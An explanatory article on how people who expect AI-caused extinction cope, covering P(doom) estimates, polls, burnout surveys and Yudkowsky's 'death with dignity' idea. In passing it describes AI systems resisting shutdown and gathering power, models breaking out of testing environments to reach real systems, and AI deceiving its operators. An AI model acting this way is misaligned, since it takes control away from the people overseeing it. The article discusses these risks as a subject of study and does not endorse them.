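# Finding meaning while expecting a catastrophe from advanced AI

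## Who expects an AI catastrophe, and what that belief involves

Some people believe that artificial intelligence may kill everyone, or permanently take control of the future away from humanity, within years or decades. Many of them work at AI companies or study the risks for a living. They hold this belief while choosing jobs, saving for old age and raising children. In the literature on how they find purpose in the meantime, "AI catastrophe" means human extinction or permanent loss of human control, not unemployment, fraud or the other harms AI may do. How the belief affects their lives depends a good deal on exactly what they expect, which varies from person to person.

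### Why some people expect it

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that the first machine more intelligent than any person would be the last invention humans needed to make, and in 1983 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would soon build one. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, retells this history to dispute it. The feared result is superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humans at every intellectual task. The proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, which Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines as a chain in which one AI system builds a better one, which builds its own successor, and so on.

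The rest of the reasoning concerns control. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, rather than writing out its behavior line by line, and nobody can yet inspect the result and predict with confidence what it will pursue in new circumstances. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a team on AI oversight at the AI company Anthropic, described the present tools as only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A misaligned system could be dangerous without hating anybody. Nearly any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has more resources, so systems with quite different goals might all resist shutdown and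 gather power, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. Some people also count a separate route, in which humans use powerful AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) covers both this route and loss of control.

Recent events made the story easier to believe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them.

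Klainerman replies that existing systems improve particular components under human direction, which is far from a self-sustaining process. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about the scenario's risks, its timing and whether it is possible at all. The belief in a coming catastrophe concerns systems that do not yet exist, and even the most worried people mostly grant that today's models could not cause one.

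### What a single figure leaves out

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent outcome. The term began in the rationalist community, the people around the forum LessWrong, where much of the early discussion of AI catastrophe took place. In October 2026, Harford (2026) called it "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*, and suggested that people who use it make up a number to avoid a tangle of considerations. Journalists often quote the figure given by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, but Axios notes that he too considers such numbers wild guesses and gut feeling.

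Even as a guess, a bare percentage is ambiguous, partly because people may mean different outcomes by it. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, published several estimates. He put about 50% on humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on AI taking over, and about 20% on most people dying. Any of these could be taken as his P(doom). The difference matters to someone deciding whether to have children, because the children would survive in some of these futures.

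A person's estimate of when sufficiently powerful AI will exist, usually called a timeline, matters about as much to how that person lives as the probability they assign to catastrophe. A 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade, spread evenly, is roughly 1% a year. The same 10% spread over the rest of the century is a much smaller annual risk, and someone now aged sixty could reasonably leave most of it out of personal plans.

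Conditions cause the most confusion. Some figures describe what will happen, all things considered; others describe what will happen *if* someone builds superintelligence, or if nobody slows down. Setting aside harm from weaker systems, the two are related like this:

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it)

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of extinction from AI, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of this conditional claim, but they wrote the book to persuade people to stop superintelligence from being built, which would make little sense if they thought it was bound to happen. Confidence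 in such a claim can therefore coexist with a much lower estimate of the overall risk. For example, someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence would be fatal, but thinks there is an even chance that governments prevent it, would put the overall risk at 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%. Christiano's more recent warning is also conditional. In a September 2026 post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that building superintelligence "without more robust alignment" would mean permanently losing control of it, and that most people could then die.

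### The range of estimates

Estimates from well-known people span almost the whole scale, and the columns on the right show that these people were seldom answering the same question.

| Who | Estimate | Given | Outcome | By when, or on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity | not stated |
| AI researchers, median of a survey | 5% | 2023 | extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | no date |
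| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | September 2026 | AI killing all humans | within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | things going "really, really badly" | not stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 50% | October 2026 | AI catastrophe | if someone creates superintelligence |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | over 95% | undated | AI catastrophe | not stated |
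| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | undated | AI catastrophe | within 100 years |

Others fall in between. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a forecasting group, gave a figure of 70 to 80% in April 2025. Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20% after allowing for the views of colleagues who worry less, and in 2024 he said it would be above 50% without that adjustment. Some researchers have since lowered their figures, and some critics reject the belief altogether.

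Surveys give a less selective but still uncertain picture. The 5% in the table is the median answer from 1,321 researchers who were asked one version of the question in 2023. The mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high answers. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that three of four wordings produced a median of 5% and the fourth produced 10%, and it treats this as a sign that the finding is robust. The 2022 edition gives some reason for doubt. Nolan reports that the typical answer that year was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe from any cause involving AI, but 10% when the question mentioned humans losing control. A narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so the wording affected the answers.

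Answers also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard University, the median reply to a similar question fell in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to the Harvard question's added condition that AI development continues "unimpeded".

Field looked for the reasons behind the spread in a survey published in February 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, and 111 replied, two thirds of them academics. He asked how far they agreed with a set of statements, which avoids some of the problems with invented percentages. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, and 42% thought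 AI that outperforms humans was too far off to be worth worrying about. The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that people can always turn off. The other saw it as a potential agent that would develop drives of its own, including self-preservation.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts, and that 63% of the whole sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. He takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But the causation could equally run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. His sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program, and the respondents who said AGI was far away did so before the advances of 2026.

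The people whose lives and advice this literature describes put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from about one in ten to near certainty. Saying that they all "expect" a catastrophe stretches the word, since someone at the lower end of Hubinger's view, 10%, thinks humanity will probably still be here in ten years. But they all judge the risk to be far too high. Axios compares it to air travel, where almost nobody would board if the manufacturer's head of safety gave one-in-ten odds of disaster for its next generation of aircraft. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that even 5% would justify shutting down the field at once, and complains of people "ghoulishly trading" their numbers at parties. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can find it intolerable as a matter of policy and still have good reason to pay into a pension, but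 that is much harder to say of someone who puts it at 95%.

### How the belief reached a mass audience

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. He was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press admit in private that they are afraid. He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

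Critics have long suspected that talk of extinction is meant to advertise how powerful the product is. Coxon's departure from Anthropic is some evidence against that in his case. He left after four months, two months before his shares in the company would have vested, Axios' *Scoop* reported, though he kept his stake in OpenAI.

Coxon's former colleagues mostly backed him. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" In the same reply he gave his figure of over 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes all three posts at length. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".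 They were describing a possibility, and Hubinger rated the danger from existing models as "low". Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* included that qualification, but it was repeated much less widely than his statement that AI could kill all humans.

The post had more than 110 million views by the next day and over 150 million by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune. Klainerman puts the total above 170 million within days. One person can account for many views, but the jump was real. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with the 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and the roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026, both over much the same concerns. He attributes the jump to existing public anger about data centers and to what economists call an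 availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it. Cascades can spread both true and false warnings, so the size of the audience is no evidence either way about the risk. But a great many people have now had to decide how to respond to a belief once confined to a few thousand specialists.

### What the belief asks of a person

Forlini complained that Coxon had left out the essential question: "What are we supposed to do about it?" This is several questions, which people who discuss the subject tend to treat as one.

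One question is whether a person who expects a catastrophe can be happy. This is a question about day-to-day mood, which psychology can study. Another is whether the person's activities still have a point. A scientist working on a cure that will take thirty years has a reason to ask this that someone cooking dinner for friends does not. This second question is easy to confuse with worries about AI that don't depend on a catastrophe. Jacob Tsimerman gave two reasons for giving up mathematical research straight after winning a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics: he feared that AI could kill everyone, and he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing. The second reason would apply even if AI were perfectly safe.

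The remaining question is what one ought to do. The mathematician Timothy Gowers admits that he put off thinking about the risk because of this question. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. His worry was about duty, so an assurance that he could still enjoy life would not have answered it. Answering one of these questions also doesn't settle the others. Someone may work on AI safety and think the work worthwhile but be miserable, while another person with the same P(doom) does nothing about the risk and is untroubled.

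Meaning in life is the feeling, or the fact, that one's life has purpose, makes sense and matters. A person can be wrong about whether their life is meaningful, and neither the feeling nor the fact is the same as happiness. Hope is wanting an outcome and thinking it possible without being sure of it. Unlike optimism, hope does not require good odds, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% can still hope to avoid it.

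Despair is the loss of hope that anything one does can bring about an outcome one cares about. It depends on what people think they can affect as well as on how bad they think the odds are, so one person may despair while another with the same estimate does not. Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and a sense of ineffectiveness caused by prolonged strain at work. Some people who expect a catastrophe report one or the other, and the two can look alike from outside. But a researcher with a P(doom) of 10% can burn out from overwork alone and may recover with rest, which will not do much for someone who has concluded that nothing can help.

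## Reports of despair and burnout

Most of what is known about despair and burnout among people who expect an AI catastrophe comes from a few therapists, one small survey and scattered forum posts. These sources describe the kinds of distress in some detail, but they provide much weaker evidence about its causes and how many people have it. The opinion polls of autumn 2026 covered far more people, but they measured worry rather than distress.

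### What therapists and forum readers describe

Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety, gives the most detailed clinical account in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (2023). He describes six patterns and illustrates each with a short sketch of a person.

Alex, an engineer at an anti-aging startup, expects AI either to destroy humanity or to create a utopia in which nobody ages. His job seems pointless either way, so he quits, and he wonders whether to bother exercising or flossing. Bella, who is anxious by temperament, can't find out whether she has one year left or five. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes it worse. Chang thinks about AI safety all day and feels cut off from relatives who find the subject only mildly interesting. Dmitry, an undergraduate, neglects everything except AI safety until he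 burns out, then becomes depressed because he can't work. Ezra applies to several AI safety organizations, gets nowhere and takes a job outside the field to pay his bills. Francesca, an academic, thinks the arguments for extinction risk are solid but wonders whether she is overreacting, since so many leading scientists are unconcerned.

Only Alex and Bella are distressed by the prospect of advanced AI itself, and Alex's trouble is not quite despair, because he would find his job equally pointless if everything went well. Ezra's problem is a crowded job market, and what happened to Dmitry could happen to a junior doctor. One reader with no involvement in AI safety commented that all six descriptions fitted them. Ivanov replied that the problems were not unique to the field but came up "way more often" among his AI safety clients than among his others. The comparison is some evidence, since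 he sees both groups. But he gives no figures, and he offers help with distress about AI at the end of the post, which will tend to attract clients who have it.

Other readers described their own experiences. One learned about the danger only after having a second child, and could not stop feeling responsible for what the children might suffer as young adults, despite recognizing that the guilt was irrational. Another found the account of Dmitry's burnout "remarkably accurate" and asked for help. A newcomer found the field less supportive than other technical fields, and pointed out that any proposal attracts heavy criticism when nobody has a great solution to alignment. By contrast, one reader stopped feeling alienated after starting a project and working with other people. Ivanov had invited comments from people who were struggling, so those who were coping well had less reason to write.

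People well inside the field give similar accounts. Yudkowsky has said that he burned himself out. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a participant's account of a 2026 residency at the AI safety center Constellation, describes "a fair amount of burnout" among the residents, some of whom felt isolated. Because the participant was observing other people, this account depends less on who chooses to speak up, but it covers only one program over one summer.

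### The 2026 survey

The only figures come from a survey by Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website Clearer Thinking, and his team. He discussed it with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers tackling large global problems. The survey covered people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), factory farming and other causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

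Respondents picked the psychological challenges they faced from a list, and the median respondent picked six. The most common were difficulty switching off from work (68%), imposter syndrome, or the fear of not being good enough for one's position (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer picked hopelessness or depression (29%) or fear of death (22%). About half (52%) thought such problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Respondents were typically strained but still functioning, and Greenberg reported that very few had what might be called a clinical disorder.

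These figures combine answers from people who work on AI and people who work on animal welfare, and someone distressed by factory farming may have no view about superintelligence. The burnout figure includes anyone with "some experience" of it, from lost motivation to being too stressed to function. People also report more problems when shown a list than they would name unaided. The most important limitation is that there was no comparison group. Early-career academics, who also compete for scarce posts in work they care about, often report long hours, imposter feelings and anxiety, so the same list might have produced similar answers in a university department.

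The survey reached a wider audience within the field through a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* attributes the post to Julian Hazell and cites it as a reason to think that burnout was not limited to the residency. But the post's figures for difficulty switching off, burnout and thoughts of leaving are Greenberg's, from the same sample of around 80 people. The post and the podcast therefore count as one piece of evidence, and the residency is a second, smaller one.

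Greenberg was also promoting a book. The episode, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, came out in July 2026, on the day his guide to self-improvement went on sale. This may have affected which findings the conversation focused on, but it is no reason to doubt the numbers.

Rodriguez also interviewed a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They said some clients first feel a high from learning about a neglected danger, which Rodriguez recalls feeling herself. A low-grade state of emergency follows, in which people compulsively check the news and feel they can't slow down. Over time, the strain can turn into burnout, often in cycles of frantic work and collapse. At least one survey respondent described such a cycle. In her summary of the episode, Rodriguez (2026) notes that some respondents felt less anxious once they began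 concrete work on the problem.

### Competing explanations

According to *Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, a post on the same forum, burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope and seldom from overwork. A person who works on something that will probably fail, and who expects to die if it does, has little motivation to continue. Even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe may make the work worth doing, but small chances do not motivate people. The post's main evidence is that many of the writer's acquaintances took weeks or months off and came back with the same problem.

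Rest should have helped if they had simply been tired, but they also came back to the same workload, manager and expiring grant, any of which could have started the trouble again. In Greenberg's figures, 59% reported burnout and only 29% reported hopelessness or depression. If much the same people answered both questions, at least half of those with burnout did not report hopelessness, which is also hard to reconcile with the claim. Hopelessness might be more common among people who work on AI, and some people may not recognize it in themselves. Still, the evidence is too weak to support the post's account of what *usually* happens.

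Overwork fits the survey better, since trouble switching off was the most common complaint. It is also clearly connected to the belief. One respondent explained that no amount of work ever feels like enough because the need is "effectively unlimited". This is close to the opposite of despair. Someone who thinks another day's work might make a difference always has a reason to give up a weekend, unlike someone who has concluded that nothing can help. A moderate P(doom) combined with confidence in one's own usefulness could therefore be more exhausting than near certainty of doom.

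Status also plays a part. Rodriguez said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she wants people to admire her for working hard and that she is partly motivated by wanting to please her manager. Greenberg worried about communities in which people compete over who can "grind themselves the hardest". Managers in such communities can make things worse by praising long hours or better by discouraging them, but nobody has measured how much difference this makes in AI safety.

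Insecure work is another possible cause of the distress. Many people enter the field through fellowships lasting a few months, then must apply for an extension, a grant or a job. Ezra's story shows how this affects someone who keeps being turned down. If so, much of the distress would remain even if the danger from AI turned out to be small, because the contracts would be just as short. Longer grants might also help people whom reassurance about AI would not.

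Distress may also come before the belief in catastrophe, since someone who is already depressed tends to expect the worst and may find a forecast of extinction more convincing. The best evidence for this is indirect. In June 2023 Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, and found that lonelier and more neurotic people (those prone to frequent, strong negative emotions) took a gloomier view of AI. The participants were recruited online, and half of them chatted with a bot for at least ten minutes before answering, according to PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. Few of them held anything like the beliefs of Yudkowsky or Hubinger, so the result may not carry over to people who do. The survey also measured these traits and views of AI only once, so it cannot show which came first. Even if low mood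 makes people more receptive to the forecast, this has no bearing on whether the forecast is right.

Different explanations can be true of different people, or of one person at different times. Dmitry starts with overwork and ends with depression. An unemployed researcher may lose hope about AI partly because job rejections have convinced him that he personally can do nothing about it.

### Telling cause from symptom

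*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* contains a two-part test for whether a person's hopelessness is causing their depression or the reverse.

1. Ask whether the hopelessness extends to other things. If most plans seem hopeless, including plans that have nothing to do with AI safety, the hopelessness is probably a symptom of depression.
2. Compare the timing. If there have been periods of depression with hope about AI safety, or of hopelessness about AI safety with good mental health, the two are probably unrelated. Someone who has put low odds on success for years and felt fine until recently should look for another cause.

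Each part rests on a reasonable idea. Low mood spreads across unrelated subjects, and a cause normally has to be present when its effect begins. If a person is gloomy about one research project and cheerful about everything else, the first question may well lead to the right answer.

The test works less well on people with a high P(doom), who need it most. Someone who is nearly certain that everybody will die within ten years has a reason to feel hopeless about a pension, a long research program and a child's education, but the test would count this as depression. Alex, who wonders about flossing, could be depressed or could be drawing the conclusion that follows from his forecast. The test can also miss depression, which often centers on whatever a person cares about most, and so may first show up in an AI safety researcher as gloom about AI safety. A better question is whether the person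 still enjoys things that a catastrophe in ten years wouldn't affect, such as dinner with friends. If they don't, a forecast about AI is a poor explanation for it.

The timing question is useful mainly for ruling out possible causes. It relies on memory, and people who are depressed tend to remember the past as worse than it was. Someone can also hold a forecast for years without distress, then become distressed by it when their circumstances change. If someone has long had low expectations and becomes depressed after the birth of a child, the test would rule out the forecast as a cause, even though the forecast and the birth together may have led to the depression.

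No study appears to have checked the test against clinical diagnoses. According to the post, exercise, meditation and medication are unlikely to help if hopelessness is the problem, so a reader who wrongly concludes that the problem is hopelessness about AI could put off treatment that would have worked. Clinicians routinely treat depression in people with cancer, whose fears are realistic, so a realistic cause is no reason to skip an assessment. It is safer to use the test as a set of questions to take to a doctor or therapist.

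Therapists can also respond badly to these fears. Cognitive behavioral therapy treats anxiety partly by changing unrealistic thoughts, and one standard exercise is to weigh the evidence for a fear. Greenberg thinks this backfires with people who have already studied the evidence and found it alarming, and Bella's experience was similar. One of Ivanov's readers asked how to find a therapist who would not mistake talk of extinction for paranoia.

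### The wider public in autumn 2026

By October 2026, therapists were also reporting fears about AI among people outside the field. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) cites a New York Times interview with Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist. Discussing fears about AI had become a regular part of Thompson's working day, even with clients who did not work in technology. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, wrote in the Deseret News of "techistential dread", which includes uncertainty about whether a new advance will increase opportunities or threaten human thriving. This is much broader than expecting extinction. Coleman also predicts that the number of such patients will rise exponentially, but a few therapists' impressions are weak evidence for that.

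Psychiatrists have begun to write about the problem too. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a 2026 review, recommends asking patients what concerns them most about an AI-driven future, whether AI has diminished their professional value, and whether they have trouble controlling their searches for AI news. Therapists told Rodriguez about similar compulsive checking. A patient who fears extinction could mention it when asked the first question, but the review emphasizes work, identity and relationships.

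Opinion polls separate the fears more clearly. Pollsters asked some Americans about the survival of humanity and others about employment, and often a majority of each group was worried.

| Source | Who ran the poll | When | What people were asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) | the university | September 2026 | future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
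| Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) | apparently Politico | September 2026 | AI ending humanity | 63% fear it could |
| Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* | The Argument, a magazine | May–June 2026 | humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% of registered voters think it likely |
| TechSpot's *Pew survey* | Pew Research Center, a nonprofit | June 2026 | jobs over the next 20 years | 71% expect fewer |
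| Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) | the university | March 2026 | job opportunities | 70% expect fewer |

None of these organizations sells AI or therapy, so they had no obvious commercial interest in a frightening result, apart from the attention it brings. Thriveworks, a therapy company, did have an obvious commercial interest in its claim that one in four Americans feels anxious about AI. The claim appears in an article published by a Seattle television station, KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026). The article counts fears about jobs, privacy and climate change as AI anxiety, alongside existential dread, and directs readers to the company's pages.

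Much of the difference between the extinction figures comes from wording. Concern that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival was at 73%, but only 27% thought extinction likely. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked about any technology ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. The September polls also came just after Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) links the result it reports to warnings from industry figures, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, attributes a similar finding to Politico. Landymore's word "terrified" is much stronger than a poll about perceived risk can justify.

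People who fear AI may be thinking of something other than a takeover. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves. In a CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI would harm people on its own, but "harm" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction. Politics also has some influence. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while it stayed at about 45% among conservatives. Both groups saw the same advances in AI, so the technology alone does not explain the rise among liberals.

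Fear for jobs has grown too. Pew's figure of 71% was up from 64% two years earlier, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that young adults' concern about AI had kept rising. Someone who expects to lose a career to AI may well be in despair, but reassurance about extinction would not help them.

People who have one of the two fears tend to have the other. In a survey by Greenberg's website Clearer Thinking, every pair among 16 worries about AI was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. A single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A person who tells a pollster that AI may end humanity may therefore be expressing general unease about AI as much as a considered forecast.

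The Argument's poll shows that believing extinction is possible can be only loosely connected to concern about AI. Jain reports that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction could happen but did not name AI. Ranking political issues does not measure distress, and a voter might be privately frightened but care more about prices when voting. But if expecting extinction reliably caused despair, more than a small minority of the voters who thought it possible would probably rank AI among their main concerns.

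### Why the rate of distress is unknown

No published study appears to have compared distress in a representative group of people who expect an AI catastrophe with distress in people of similar age and occupation who don't. The rate of distress among those who expect a catastrophe is therefore unknown, as is whether it is higher than among their colleagues. A fairly ordinary study could measure both by giving the two groups a standard questionnaire for depression, anxiety or burnout.

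Existing tools each supply part of what is needed to measure despair among people who expect an AI catastrophe. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* uses the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which has 21 items on learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, its effects on society and the creepiness of humanoid machines. None of its four dimensions is devoted to extinction, so someone who has never heard that AI might cause it could still score high. By contrast, psychologists studying distress about climate change have scales made for the purpose. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* describes research by Matthew Billet and colleagues, who measured beliefs about the end of the world in 1,409 Americans and found that about a third expected it within their lifetime. Some of these beliefs are religious, and expecting an end that brings salvation has different emotional consequences from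 expecting one that brings nothing. In *Existential Anxiety and Psychological Defense Mechanisms in the AI Era*, a Columbia University study that comes closer to what is needed, Zhou (2026) compares people with high and low anxiety about AI and predicts that the more anxious will rely more on defenses such as denial. But because the study sorts people by how anxious they are, it cannot show how anxious people who expect a catastrophe tend to be.

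The available accounts describe people who selected themselves. Therapists see people who seek help, a forum post about mental health attracts readers who recognize their own troubles, and a survey about psychological challenges appeals most to people who have them. This can greatly inflate the reported rates. If people with burnout were three times as likely as others to answer Greenberg's survey, the 59% burnout rate among respondents would correspond to about 32% in the whole group.

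The bias can also make a survey understate burnout. People who burned out badly may have left the field before anyone surveyed them, or may be too tired to fill in a questionnaire. Others may keep quiet because they fear losing their next grant. If people with burnout were only half as likely to answer, a reported 59% would correspond to a true rate of about 74%. A larger survey recruited in the same way would be more precise but equally biased. Researchers would do better to start from a full list of an organization's staff, including those who have left, and seek replies from nearly all of them.

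## The "death with dignity" proposal

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard to, so people who cared about the problem should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Many readers could not tell whether he was joking. He mostly wasn't, and despite its bleak title, the post made a fairly practical proposal for how to keep working on a problem that one expects to go unsolved.

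### A problem of motivation

Yudkowsky's pessimism predated his 2022 post. According to MIRI's own history, its leaders had concluded by 2020 that existing research, including their own, was unlikely to succeed in time, and had started "chasing what scraps of hope remained". In the post, Yudkowsky argued that research into the inner workings of AI models might, at best, let somebody warn that a system could be planning to deceive its operators. He expected that managers would ask what to do, nobody would know, and they would carry on because rivals were close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he thought, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

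For someone who believes all this, further effort can feel pointless even when it isn't. Doubling humanity's chance of survival would be a huge achievement, but a chance that starts close to zero will still be close to zero afterwards. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, an explainer, points out that people in this position often do nothing instead of doing whatever has the best chance of working. It describes three ways to avoid this. People can change their psychology so that tiny chances motivate them, which is very hard. They can change their beliefs and decide that the odds are better than they look. Or they can change their goal, as Yudkowsky proposed.

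The explainer argues that changing the goal does less damage than adopting a false belief. Beliefs depend on one another, so a researcher who convinces himself that his project will work may then misjudge rival projects, the time left and the need for a backup. A substitute goal causes trouble only when it leads him to do something that the original goal would not.

Yudkowsky proposes that people aim to put up a better fight before humanity dies, instead of aiming for survival. He thinks it would be sadder for humanity to die without a serious attempt at alignment than after one, because people would die wondering whether an attempt would have been enough. On this view, MIRI's failed research was worth doing, and so is giving a company a warning that it hears but ignores. An individual can also achieve this goal, since one person can help humanity fight slightly better even though nobody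 can personally guarantee its survival.

### Dignity points

Yudkowsky also gave dignity a unit. A dignity point is one bit added to humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, then

log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds of survival, or the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1 and log odds of 0, and lower probabilities give negative log odds. Because the logarithm is in base 2, adding one bit doubles the odds. For example, a 10% chance of survival has odds of 1 to 9, and one more bit raises them to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

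| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points | Log odds before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 0.2% | 0.1 | −9.96, −8.96 |
| 10% | about 18% | 8.2 | −3.17, −2.17 |
| 50% | about 67% | 16.7 | 0, 1 |
| 90% | about 95% | 4.7 | 3.17, 4.17 |

Each of these improvements earns one dignity point, although the gain in probability at 50% is about 167 times the gain at 0.1%. The unit uses log odds so that work done when survival is very unlikely counts as much as it would at any other starting point, even if the gain in probability seems like nothing. Yudkowsky joked that a project could earn a point by doubling the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". He was rounding, since doubling a true zero would change nothing and its logarithm would be undefined.

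One commenter sketched a justification for log odds that doesn't depend on morale. Suppose that humanity solves alignment only if the quality of its research reaches some threshold, *T*. The quality it will reach is uncertain and follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with mean *m* and spread *s*. The natural logarithm of the odds of success is then (*m* − *T*)/*s*, so work that raises *m* by a given amount adds the same amount to the log odds, however high the threshold is. This result is exact only for a logistic distribution, and nobody knows which distribution is right, but the model shows why bits might be a sensible measure of progress when people disagree about how high the threshold is.

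Paul Christiano, who thought the risk much lower, disliked most of the post's wording and disagreed with most of its factual claims, but he liked this feature of it. He imagined a theoretical breakthrough that lowered his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Both changes come to roughly one bit, though the first is ten percentage points and the second is one, so the two men could agree on how much the breakthrough had helped while disagreeing about how likely everyone was to die.

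Humanity would need about ten bits to go from a 0.1% chance of survival to even odds. Yudkowsky expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits between them, and bad news to lower the odds again. Four bits would raise a 0.1% chance to only about 1.6%.

### Rules for people who expect to lose

Much of the post is questions and answers about how to behave. Yudkowsky spends the longest on the temptation to assume something comforting and false in order to have a plan. The reasoning is that if a scheme can't work, everyone will die anyway, so its inventor may as well act as if it will.

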